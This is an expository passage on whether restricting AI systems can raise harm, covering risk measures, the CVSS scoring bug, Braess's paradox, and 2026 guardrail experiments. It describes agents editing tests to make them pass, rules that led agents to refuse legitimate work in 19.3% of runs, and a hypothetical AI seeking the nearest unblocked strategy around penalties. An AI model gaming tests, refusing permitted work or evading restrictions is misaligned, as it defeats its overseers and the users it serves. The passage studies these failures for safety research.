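$$\rho(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[X].$$

For expected harm, $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the original probabilities, and for the maximum it contains every possible assignment. For conditional value at risk at 5%, it contains every assignment that makes no scenario more than 20 times as likely as it was. Taking the highest expected harm over $\mathcal{P}$ suits an evaluator who trusts her list of scenarios but not her probabilities. It is also monotone, because lowering harms cannot raise the expected harm under any $p$, and so cannot raise the highest.

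### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Engineers often add a margin for uncertainty to an average, for instance by reporting the mean plus two standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean.

Suppose the office agent is certain to cause a loss of 10. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0, so the score is 10. The owner then adds a check that prevents the loss one time in ten. The mean falls to 9, but the standard deviation rises to $10\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$. The standard deviation term therefore raises the score to $9 + 2 \times 3 = 15$, even though the largest possible loss is still 10.

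If the loss of 10 occurs with probability $p$, the score is

$$10\left(p + 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right).$$

The score peaks at about 16.2 when $p$ is about 0.72 and returns to 10 only when $p$ falls to 0.2, so the check would have to prevent more than 80% of losses before the agent scored better than with no check. A smaller multiplier doesn't remove the fault. With $k$ standard deviations instead of two, the score stays above 10 until $p$ falls to $1/(1+k^2)$, so even with one standard deviation the check must prevent more than half of the losses.

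Majumdar and Pavone show that mean plus variance is not monotone either. In their example, two controllers face four equally likely disturbances. The first incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second incurs costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never has a higher cost, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, because its costs are more spread out. A robot minimizing this measure would choose the second controller, despite its higher cost under the first disturbance.

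The mean plus two standard deviations satisfies every axiom of coherence except monotonicity, so satisfying the other axioms does not guarantee monotonicity. One fix is to count only deviations above the mean and multiply them by at most 1. In the example with a loss of 10, the corrected measure is 10 before the check and about 9.95 after it.

### Rates and averages over a changing set of runs

A system's failure rate per answer can double even when the system gives fewer harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers in 1,000, a rate of 1%. Its operator then installs a filter that blocks 600 harmless answers and 2 harmful ones. The chatbot now delivers 398 answers, 8 of them harmful, so the rate is about 2%.

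The harmful share of answers rose because the filter removed 60.2% of all answers but only 20% of the harmful ones. Any filter that removes a smaller percentage of harmful answers than of all answers raises this share. Dividing the number of harmful answers by the 1,000 requests instead gives 1% before filtering and 0.8% after.

The rate per answer is still the right measure for some purposes. If the operator needs 1,000 delivered answers and keeps sending similar requests until she has them, about 20 of them will be harmful with the filter and about 10 without it. An evaluator should therefore choose the denominator based on what will stay fixed when the system is in use.

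Mean severity given harm, the basis of Rabanser and colleagues' severity score, has the same defect, because its denominator is the number of harmful runs. Suppose that in 100 runs the office agent causes a harm of 50 twice and a harm of 5 eight times. The ten harmful runs average 14. If a constraint prevents the eight small harms and changes nothing else, the average rises to 50. Conditional value at risk also averages the worst runs, but it always includes the same number of runs. At $\alpha = 5\%$ it averages the worst five of the 100 runs, so the constraint lowers it from 23 to 20, because three of those five now do no harm.

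| Measure | Before | After | Can it rise when no run gets worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 50 | 50 | no |
| Expected harm | 1.4 | 1.0 | no |
| Value at risk, 5% | 5 | 0 | no |
| Conditional value at risk, 5% | 23 | 20 | no |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 15.5 | 15.0 | yes |
| Failure rate per answer | 10% | 2% | yes, if fewer answers go out |
| Mean severity given harm | 14 | 50 | yes |

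Mean severity is the only measure that rises in this example. The mean plus two standard deviations falls here even though it is not monotone in general, so a few plausible test cases are not enough to show that a measure is monotone.

A common shortcut for conditional value at risk is not monotone. It averages all outcomes at or above the value at risk, which Akella and colleagues offer as the more intuitive reading. The shortcut agrees with the definition when no two outcomes tie at the cutoff, but coarse harm scales produce many ties. Suppose 10 runs out of 100 cause a harm of 10 and the other 90 cause a harm of 5. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the value at risk is 5, so the shortcut averages all 100 runs and gives 5.5. A constraint then makes 85 of the milder runs harmless. The value at risk is still 5, but only 15 runs now reach it, so the shortcut gives 8.3. The full definition averages exactly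 the worst ten runs and gives 10 both times.

### The CVSS score that fell when it should have risen

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a published standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, had a fault of this kind for four years. It is maintained by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams. The payment card industry adopted version 2 of CVSS and required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

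A CVSS base score describes a flaw in general, and an analyst can adapt it to one organisation by calculating an environmental score. She rates how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the organisation would lose, and how important each is to the organisation. Raising any of these ratings should raise the score or leave it unchanged.

FIRST (2019) reported a counterexample in version 3.0. The flaw threatens a high loss of integrity and availability, and availability matters greatly to the organisation. Its environmental score is 5.6 when the loss of confidentiality is low but 5.5 when that loss is high and everything else is the same. A safeguard such as encryption that reduced the loss of confidentiality from high to low would therefore have made the flaw look more severe.

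The formula first combines the three losses into one number $m$, which the standard caps at 0.915. If the flaw lets an attacker cause damage outside the component that contains it, which CVSS calls a change of scope, version 3.0 then computes the impact as

$$7.52\,(m - 0.029) - 3.25\,(m - 0.02)^{15}.$$

The subtracted term is meant to limit the highest scores. Because of the fifteenth power, it is negligible for small $m$ but grows quickly near the top of the range. Above about $m = 0.895$, it grows faster than the first term, so the impact falls as $m$ increases.

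NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the repaired formula:

$$7.52\,(m - 0.029) - 3.25\,(0.9731\,m - 0.02)^{13}.$$

Working through both versions for FIRST's example gives these figures:

| | Low loss of confidentiality | High loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss $m$ | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| First term | 6.5309 | 6.6627 |
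| Subtracted term, v3.0 | 0.4575 | 0.6155 |
| Impact, v3.0 | 6.0734 | 6.0472 |
| Environmental score, v3.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Subtracted term, v3.1 | 0.4134 | 0.5347 |
| Impact, v3.1 | 6.1175 | 6.1280 |
| Environmental score, v3.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Rounding made the error larger. The impact fell by less than 0.03, but CVSS rounds up to the next tenth at two points in the calculation, and the two cases were on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In version 3.1, the impact rises slightly and the final scores are equal, which is enough for weak monotonicity.

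The base score contains the same fifteenth power but does not show the fault, because no two base ratings both fall in the range where the curve declines. When the loss of all three properties is high, $m$ is about 0.915, and the next highest combination gives 0.849. The environmental score weights each loss by its importance, which produces values between these two. FIRST found that the problem arose only when the scope changed and the organisation rated at least one property as highly important.

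FIRST chose the repair that would change the fewest existing scores. Multiplying $m$ by a constant would have been enough to remove the fault, but also lowering the exponent to 13 changed fewer scores. The constant is the largest that fixes every instance of the fault. Together with a more precise rounding rule, the repair raised fewer than 7% of environmental scores and lowered fewer than 1%, each by 0.1. Version 4.0 has no scope rating, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

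The fault probably went unnoticed because nobody designed the formula from principles. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, describe how FIRST's experts sorted real flaws into severity levels and then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to them. The standard gives no reason for the fifteenth power. Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the experts to compare 66 common types of flaw, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that matched the experts' combined ranking. The official base scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. They conclude that security staff can use the base equation without understanding how it works. The study did not cover environmental scores, but a reversal of 0.1 would be smaller than even the average difference it found, so a good average fit to expert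 opinion doesn't establish monotonicity. Because the list of ratings is finite, designers can test monotonicity directly by raising each rating one step in every combination and checking that the score never falls.

### Other properties a worst-case metric might need

Monotonicity alone is easy to achieve, since a metric that gives every system the same score never rises when someone adds a constraint. A worst-case metric must also be tied to harm, and a minimal requirement is that it equal $c$ whenever a harm of $c$ is certain. Every coherent measure meets this requirement, because homogeneity gives $\rho(0) = 0$ and translation invariance then gives $\rho(c) = c$.

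A worst-case metric must not change when an operator adds an idle constraint, meaning one that leaves the system's behaviour and the resulting harm exactly as they were. Otherwise, operators can improve their scores with constraints that do nothing. Any measure calculated from harms alone has this property, but scores calculated from a list of controls may not. Iyer and Babu's count of risky tools, for example, falls when an operator hides a money-transfer tool that the agent could not have used anyway because the payment system was offline. Monotonicity guarantees the property if the evaluator orders configurations by their possible behaviours. Two configurations with the same behaviours then each count as at least as constrained as the other, so neither can score higher. There is no such guarantee if the evaluator orders configurations by their lists of constraints.

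A configuration's risk score should not depend on the order in which the operator switched on its constraints. The maximum over possible behaviours meets this requirement, but a scoring rule that applies deductions one after another may not. Suppose one control halves the score and another subtracts 20. Starting from 80, halving first gives 20 and subtracting first gives 30, although the final configuration is the same. The requirement applies only to constraints that are in force before a run begins. Cutting the network after the agent has sent out records should give a different score from cutting it beforehand, because the order changes what happens.

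Even with an order-independent metric, the risk reduction attributed to each constraint depends on the order in which constraints are added. In the office agent's original table, switching off the network lowers the worst case from 80 to 50, and making files read-only then lowers it to 30. In the opposite order, making files read-only leaves the worst case at 80, and switching off the network then lowers it to 30. An operator who tests restrictions one at a time could discard the read-only setting as useless.

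**Continuity.** Harm scores are rough judgements, so a small change in them should not cause a large change in the metric. Monotonicity and translation invariance together guarantee this. If two assessments $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most $d$ in every scenario, then $X \le Y + d$, so $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y) + d$. The same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped, so the metric changes by at most $d$.

The maximum is not continuous in probabilities. If a leak with a harm of 80 is the only danger, the maximum stays at 80 until the leak becomes impossible, then drops to 0. Value at risk at 5% also jumps from 80 to 0, when the probability of the leak falls to 5%. Conditional value at risk at the same level declines smoothly from 80 below that probability, reaching 16 when the probability is 1%. A true worst-case metric can't be continuous in this sense because it is meant to be independent of probability. An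 evaluator who wants credit for making a disaster rarer should report conditional value at risk alongside the maximum.

Majumdar and Pavone also require consistency over time for systems that act in steps. If one plan is less risky than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it should be less risky today. Conditional value at risk can violate this requirement. Suppose an agent always causes a harm of 52 without a constraint. With the constraint, two situations are equally likely after the first step. In the first, the agent causes a harm of 100 with probability 1/4 and otherwise none. In the second, it always causes a harm of 40. At $\alpha = 50\%$, the conditional value at risk is 50 in the first situation and 40 in the second, both below 52. But assessed from the start it is 55, because the worst half of all runs combines the harms of 100 from the first situation with harms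 of 40 from the second.

The monotonicity axiom still holds, since a harm of 100 is worse than 52. But an evaluator who assesses the agent after its first step would approve the constraint, and one who assesses it at the start would reject it. Majumdar and Pavone propose working backwards, applying the measure at each step to the risk calculated for the next. They admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret. The maximum does not have this problem, because the largest harm overall is always the largest of the harms still possible at the next step.

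**Subadditivity.** Value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose two agents each have an independent 3% chance of a leak with a harm of 80. At the 5% level, each agent's value at risk is 0, but the pair's is 80 because the chance of at least one leak is 5.9%. Follmer and Schied, in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, discuss a related condition, convexity, under which dividing resources between two options should not increase risk. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity for low-level control. A humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean.

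A worst-case metric can be monotone without being subadditive, as value at risk is. The mean plus two standard deviations is subadditive but not monotone. The maximum is subadditive, so an evaluator can add the worst cases of two agents to get an upper limit for the pair. This limit holds only if the harm they do together is the sum of the harms they would do separately. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records but have no network access, while another has network access but no records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if they can exchange messages. The sum of their separate worst cases would not include that leak.

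## How a restriction can change what the system and people do

A restriction sometimes rules out the action a system was going to take. The system then does something else, which may cause more harm. This can happen even when all four premises of the subset proof hold, because the proof is about which actions are possible and doesn't establish which one the system will choose.

Suppose the office agent has to get a report to a client. It can email the report (a), upload it to a public file-sharing site (b), or leave it in a shared folder until an employee sends it (c). The agent scores each action by how useful it is for getting the report to the client, without considering harm, and always picks the available action with the highest score.

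| Action | Usefulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| a: email | 10 | 1 |
| b: public site | 9 | 20 |
| c: shared folder | 5 | 0 |

With no restrictions, the agent emails the report and causes a harm of 1. If the owner bans emailed attachments, the agent uploads the report to the public site instead, and realised harm rises to 20. The worst case is 20 before and after the ban, because the agent could have used the public site all along.

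| Banned | Agent's choice | Realised harm | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a | 1 | 20 |
| a | b | 20 | 20 |
| b | a | 1 | 1 |
| c | a | 1 | 20 |
| a and b | c | 0 | 0 |

Banning *b* lowers the worst case to 1 and makes it safe to ban *a* afterwards. Realised harm stays at 1, however, so the ban looks pointless to someone who watches only what the agent does. An owner who bans *a* first and *b* second sees realised harm go from 1 to 20 to 0, and she might well give up after the first ban.

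The worst case still limits the damage. In any single run, realised harm cannot exceed the worst case of the restricted configuration, which cannot exceed the old worst case:

$$H(D) \le R(D) \le R(C).$$

Realised harm can therefore rise by at most $R(C) - H(C)$, which is 19 here. This limit is large, and so offers little reassurance, when an agent could do great damage but in practice does almost none.

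### When removing an option changes nothing

Decision theorists have a condition for this, called contraction consistency. It requires a system that picks $x$ from a set of options $S$ to also pick $x$ from any subset $T \subseteq S$ that contains $x$. (Herman Chernoff stated the condition in 1954, and Amartya Sen later named it property α.) Any system that ranks its options in a fixed order and takes the top one satisfies the condition, because an option that beats everything in $S$ also beats everything in $T$. Removing an option that such a system was not going to choose does not change its behaviour or the harm it does, as the rows for b and c show.

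Some simple rules break the condition. For example, suppose an agent is told to buy from the second-cheapest supplier. If three suppliers charge 10, 12 and 15, it buys at 12. If the owner then blocks the cheapest supplier, which the agent never used, the agent switches to the one charging 15. Agents built on language models may also break the condition, because removing a tool changes the text the model reads.

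When the owner removes the chosen option, contraction consistency does not limit how harmful the replacement is. A fixed ranking guarantees that the agent switches to the runner-up, which cannot be more useful by the agent's own score, and that it keeps this choice if the owner then removes lower-ranked options. Neither guarantee is about harm unless the ranking takes harm into account.

An agent that chooses at random has no single runner-up. A common model of such choices is R. Duncan Luce's choice rule (1959), under which the remaining options keep their relative odds when one disappears. Let $p$ be the probability of the removed option, $h$ its harm, and $H$ the agent's expected harm before the ban. Expected harm afterwards is

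$$H' = \frac{H - p\,h}{1 - p},$$

and this is greater than $H$ exactly when $h < H$. So under Luce's rule, banning anything less harmful than the agent's average raises expected harm. If the agent emails the report 70% of the time, uploads it 20% of the time and uses the folder 10% of the time, its expected harm is 4.7. Banning email raises this to 13.3, and even banning the harmless folder raises it to 5.2. Banning the public site lowers it to about 0.9.

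### The nearest unblocked strategy

A system blocked from doing one thing tends to do something very similar instead. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, and Arbital's entry of that name, in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts planning research into a new one. They penalise forcing any drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then considers paying humans to do it.

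The AI maximises a score $U_i$ in round $i$, and its best option $X_i$ is one the programmers dislike. They add a penalty $P_i$, which gives a new score $U_{i+1}$. Once the AI can think of more options, its new best option $X_{i+1}$ is very similar to $X_i$ but just escapes the penalty. The two are similar because whatever made $X_i$ score highly also makes similar options score highly. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the original.

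Arbital gives three preconditions for a system to respond to a blocked option by finding a similar one. First, the system must be searching for ways to meet some criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option similar to the blocked one. Noughts and crosses does not meet this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is strategically almost the same. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have one, because the rules settle which final positions count as wins.

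Replacing heroin with cocaine leaves the harm about the same, so the entry mainly predicts that narrow bans achieve little. A restriction raises realised harm only if the next choice is worse than the one it replaces, as the public site is worse than email. The imaginary AI also keeps gaining options as it becomes more capable. The new options can raise the worst case, but they don't come from the penalties.

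Arbital recommends listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, prefer one broad prohibition to many narrow ones. Their AI would learn from an adjudication body's rulings to predict which of its plans violate rights such as life and property, and would discard those plans before acting. A broad prohibition leaves fewer close substitutes for the banned action. In the example, a ban on "exposing the report outside the company's own systems and the client's" would cover the public site. According to Arbital's entry, such broad categories would probably be hard to teach, because labelled examples made by people are unlikely to cover everything people care about.

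A critic commenting on the entry argues that nobody is likely to build an advanced AI to "maximise X, except for Y" because the design is so obviously unworkable. The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich domain whatever their designers intend. This disagreement is about future designs, but an owner who bans emailed attachments today is already adding an exception to an existing agent, and she faces this problem if the agent looks for workarounds.

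### The theory of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) show a related result in economics. If an economy cannot meet one of the several conditions for its best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Correcting one fault while another remains can therefore make things worse.

The standard illustration is a monopolist that pollutes. Suppose customers buy $100 - p$ units at price $p$, and each unit costs 20 to make and does 50 of damage to people living nearby. The monopolist maximises its profit by charging 60 and selling 40 units. The net benefit, which is everyone's gains minus the damage, is 400. A regulator then forbids any price above cost, and sales double to 80 units. Pollution also doubles, because the high price had been limiting it, and the net benefit falls to −800. Without pollution, the same rule would have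 raised the net benefit from 2,400 to 3,200.

In the three-action example, the remaining fault is that the agent's score ignores harm. If the agent subtracted harm from usefulness, the scores would be 9 for email, −11 for the public site and 5 for the folder. If email were then banned, the agent would choose the folder, and realised harm would fall from 1 to 0. Any weight on harm above 0.2 would be enough to make the public site score below the folder.

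Optimising an incomplete score can cause harm even when no action is banned. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI with limited resources that optimises a score covering only some of the attributes people value. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. In their example, a recommender system's score includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first, then plateaus and falls quickly as the optimiser diverts resources from the omitted attributes.

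Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that designers who keep revising the score can, in theory, keep gaining from the system. This is more hopeful than Arbital's story of endless patches, probably because the paper's model has a fixed list of attributes, while in the drug example the next bad option is not on anyone's list.

### Braess's paradox

With several decision-makers, a restriction can change the outcome for everyone because each responds to the others. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that closing a road can shorten every driver's journey.

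In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through junction A or junction B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ cars use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. A short link from A to B takes almost no time.

With the link open, everyone drives to A, because that road takes at most 40 minutes and the road to B takes 45. At A, everyone takes the link for the same reason. Each journey takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone, since leaving A by the wide road would take $40 + 45 = 85$. If the city closes the link, the drivers split evenly between the two routes, and each journey takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

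The effect depends on which road the city closes:

| Closed | Actual journey (minutes) | Longest possible journey (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 80 | 85 |
| link from A to B | 65 | 85 |
| A to End | 80 | 85 |
| Start to A | 85 | 85 |

If harm is measured by journey time, these closures lower realised harm, leave it unchanged or raise it, while the worst case stays at 85 throughout. The drivers in the second row gain from losing a route because each driver's journey time depends on the routes the others choose. A single optimiser, such as a driver alone on the roads, could never gain this way, because she could always have ignored the route.

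Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, simulated traffic in Boston, London and New York and found streets whose closure would reduce delays. The simulations do not suggest that closing streets usually helps. An operator restricting one of several agents that share resources would likewise need to study the whole group, because the restricted agent's behaviour alone does not show the overall effect.

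### Risk compensation

People may take more risks when they feel better protected. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that this response had cancelled out the benefit of American car safety rules. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices the rules required, but Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. His time-series data suggested that the rules saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, although his cross-sectional data did not show this pattern.

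Behaviour has to change a lot to cancel out the whole benefit of a restriction. The US road safety agency estimates that a seat belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45%. Serious crashes would have to become about 82% more frequent ($1/0.55 \approx 1.82$) for belted occupants to be as likely to die as they were without belts. Pedestrians get no benefit from the belt, so any increase in careless driving makes them worse off.

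Later evidence on seat belts goes against Peltzman. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used records of belt use across the United States. They found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government assumed, and found no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found, however, that Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as those without them.

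The difference plausibly arises because a driver notices better brakes every time she uses them, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until she crashes. If so, a visible control such as an approval prompt is more likely to make people careless than a background quota. The road studies do not show how large this effect would be for AI systems.

Whether risk compensation can raise the worst case depends on whom the evaluator counts as part of the system. In the earlier example, a wrong payment did more harm once the accounts department stopped checking bank statements. If the evaluator treats the department as outside the system, its carelessness changes the harm function, and the worst case can rise. If she includes the department in the system, its carelessness was always possible, so the worst case was already that high before the restriction.

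### Safety measures that postpone failure

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne apply a similar idea to AI development as a whole. *AI Safety*, their paper about the climber and her chalk, argues that safety measures may be dangerous because they postpone failure until AI is more powerful. The argument has four premises:

- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
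- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- **Common Decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse than not taking it, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The paper exempts ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because safer instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

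Suppose an AI system has a power of 1 in its first year and gains 1 each year, and a failure causes harm equal to ten times its power at the time. If it has a 50% chance of failing each year, the first failure comes in year 2 on average, with an expected harm of 20. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance to 10% delays the first failure to year 10 on average and raises its expected harm to 100. But if the system keeps running after every failure, the safeguard lowers expected total harm over the first ten years from 275 to 55. The safeguard therefore backfires only if the first failure prevents later ones or makes them much less likely.

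The Getting Worse premise departs from the subset proof's assumption of fixed harm because it makes the harm of a failure grow with the system's power. The Comparison premise links that power to the safety measure. An evaluator could keep harm fixed by treating "fail at low power" and "fail at high power" as different behaviours, but would then have to ask whether the high-power failure was possible before the safety measure. If it was, only realised harm has risen. If developers could never have reached that level of power without the measure, the measure added a behaviour and was not a pure restriction.

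### Replies to the argument

*AI Safety* considers three kinds of reply. The first, which it calls Optimism, denies that failure is certain. On the paper's premises, a longer wait means a worse disaster, so making disasters rarer is not enough. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. The paper argues that this is unlikely because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires fine control while causing damage does not. Even if AI helps with safety, danger may sometimes outpace it for a while. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne return to these obstacles in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), and stress that small risks add up over thousands of years. For example, a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls, which an optimist disputes.

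Mitigation is meant to limit the damage when failure happens, as a net under the climber would. The paper argues that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may also affect when failures happen. If harm grows steeply with power, making the date of failure less predictable raises expected harm even if the average date stays the same. For example, if harm equals the square of the year, a certain failure in year 5 causes 25 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 causes 41 on average. The paper does concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because they would help the climber get higher and also slow her fall.

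According to Holism, we should not look only at the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The paper classes Holism as a challenge to Comparison, but this example undermines Getting Worse, because the first attack is worse but the overall result is better. The paper replies that an AI catastrophe, unlike these attacks, is not certain. It adds that an AI with a good safety record may attract more funding, which could make the catastrophe happen sooner. Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure, or that AI's benefits will outweigh the harm. The paper considers the first hope too optimistic and the second too speculative to rely on.

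Another objection comes from a LessWrong comment on the *AI Safety* abstract. The commenter, who had only skimmed the paper, pointed out that the main safety measure many people want is a pause in development. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the Comparison premise does not apply to it. The premise also doesn't apply to many restrictions on individual agents. Cutting off the office agent's network doesn't make the agent more powerful when it fails, unless the owner feels safe enough to give it more important work.

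Since *AI Safety* appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, the debate has moved to whether accidents could lead to a ban on dangerous AI research. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that they could, if an accident is large enough, clearly due to AI and hard to blame on a fixable detail. Preventing smaller accidents might then make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for such an uncertain benefit. They add that companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, that a huge one might come too late, and that a deceptive AI might give no warning at all. They would rather use public anger about job losses to build support for a ban.

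Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that they propose only to use accidents that happen anyway, and that this is neither causing accidents nor allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They also doubt the alternative, because labour unrest has usually only delayed automation. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, questions whether very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflict need not end in destruction, as relations between states show, but note that deterrence works only between roughly comparable powers.

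None of these replies includes evidence that early accidents would stop development. In the calculation above, the safeguard raises expected harm from 20 to 100 if they would, and lowers it from 275 to 55 if they would not.

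## Experiments on restricted AI agents

In 2026, several research teams ran language-model agents with and without a constraint, or with narrower and wider powers, and counted how often the agents misbehaved. These counts measure actual harm, not the worst case, so they can test only the claim that a constraint cannot increase actual harm. Most of the studies are preprints, and several test only one or two models.

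The constraints differ in how much choice they leave the model. An instruction is a written rule, which the model can disobey. Advice is feedback on a particular action the model is considering, and the model can ignore it. An enforced block is software that stops an action whatever the model decides.

### Instructions drawn from past failures

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) used 461 records of earlier failures to write 15 rules for coding agents. Each rule has a trigger, a forbidden action, any exceptions and a safer alternative. Under one rule, when a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the program and must not edit the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test. The agent reads the rules relevant to its task, but its permissions stay the same and no software enforces the rules.

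The experiment used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of its 100 tasks combined ordinary programming work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs in all. Three reviewers assessed every run and called it abnormal if the agent went beyond the task, damaged the repository, recovered unsafely from an error or made claims without evidence.

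| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs | 207 of 300 (69.0%) | 80 of 300 (26.7%) |
| Trap handled correctly | 75 (25.0%) | 188 (62.7%) |
| All legitimate work completed | 147 (49.0%) | 126 (42.0%) |
| Legitimate work refused or dropped needlessly | 0 | 58 (19.3%) |
| Whole task successful | 65 (21.7%) | 105 (35.0%) |

The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that.

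The reviewers also judged the effect of the rules in each of the 300 runs that used them. They found that the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, although 29 of these also lost some legitimate work. The rules introduced an abnormal action in 7 runs. Another 25 runs lost legitimate work without any change in safety, and the remaining 139 showed no effect.

Those 7 runs are weak evidence that the rules caused harm. Suppose the agent misbehaves on some task one time in ten, with or without the rules. About 20% of the time, three runs without the rules will all be clean and at least one of three runs with them will not. The reviewers could also tell which runs used the rules, because the rules appeared in the record, and this may have biased them toward seeing improvement. Neither problem plausibly explains the whole fall from 207 abnormal runs to 80.

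### Advice and blocks from the same predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared advice with enforced blocks on the same models and tasks. In both versions, a language model predicts the outcome of a proposed action. In the advisory version, the agent can ask for a prediction and is free to ignore it. In the enforced version, the software checks every eligible action before it happens. If the prediction is bad enough, the agent has to propose another action, which the software also checks.

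The team tested four models on two benchmarks. For digital workflows, a safety score from 0 to 100 measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, resources and information flow. For physical household tasks, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the benchmark's safety checks.

| Tasks | Model | No prediction | Advice | Enforced block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
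| Digital | Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Digital | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| Digital | GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| Digital | GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| Household | Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Household | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| Household | GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| Household | GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

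On the digital tasks, the enforced block raised the safety score of all four models, while advice raised two scores and lowered two. On the household tasks, the block helped Gemini-3.7-Flash a great deal, but the other three models did slightly or moderately worse.

These household results are not good evidence that blocking did harm. The measure combines safety with success, so it also falls when an agent merely fails to finish a task. It is also noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a prediction on the household tasks, yet its result was 5.5 points lower when predictions were available. Either the drop was due to chance or the mention of a prediction tool changed the model's behaviour. Of the three drops under the enforced block, only GLM-5.3-Flash's (7.1 points) was larger.

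Advice changed what the agents did without making them much safer. On the digital tasks, agents that asked for a prediction changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases assessed. The predictions were often poor, particularly about risks several steps ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then fed Qwen3.5-27B bad predictions while keeping the block in place. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, the highest in the experiment, but task completion dropped from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. A rise in the safety score under a block may therefore reflect unfinished tasks as well as better choices.

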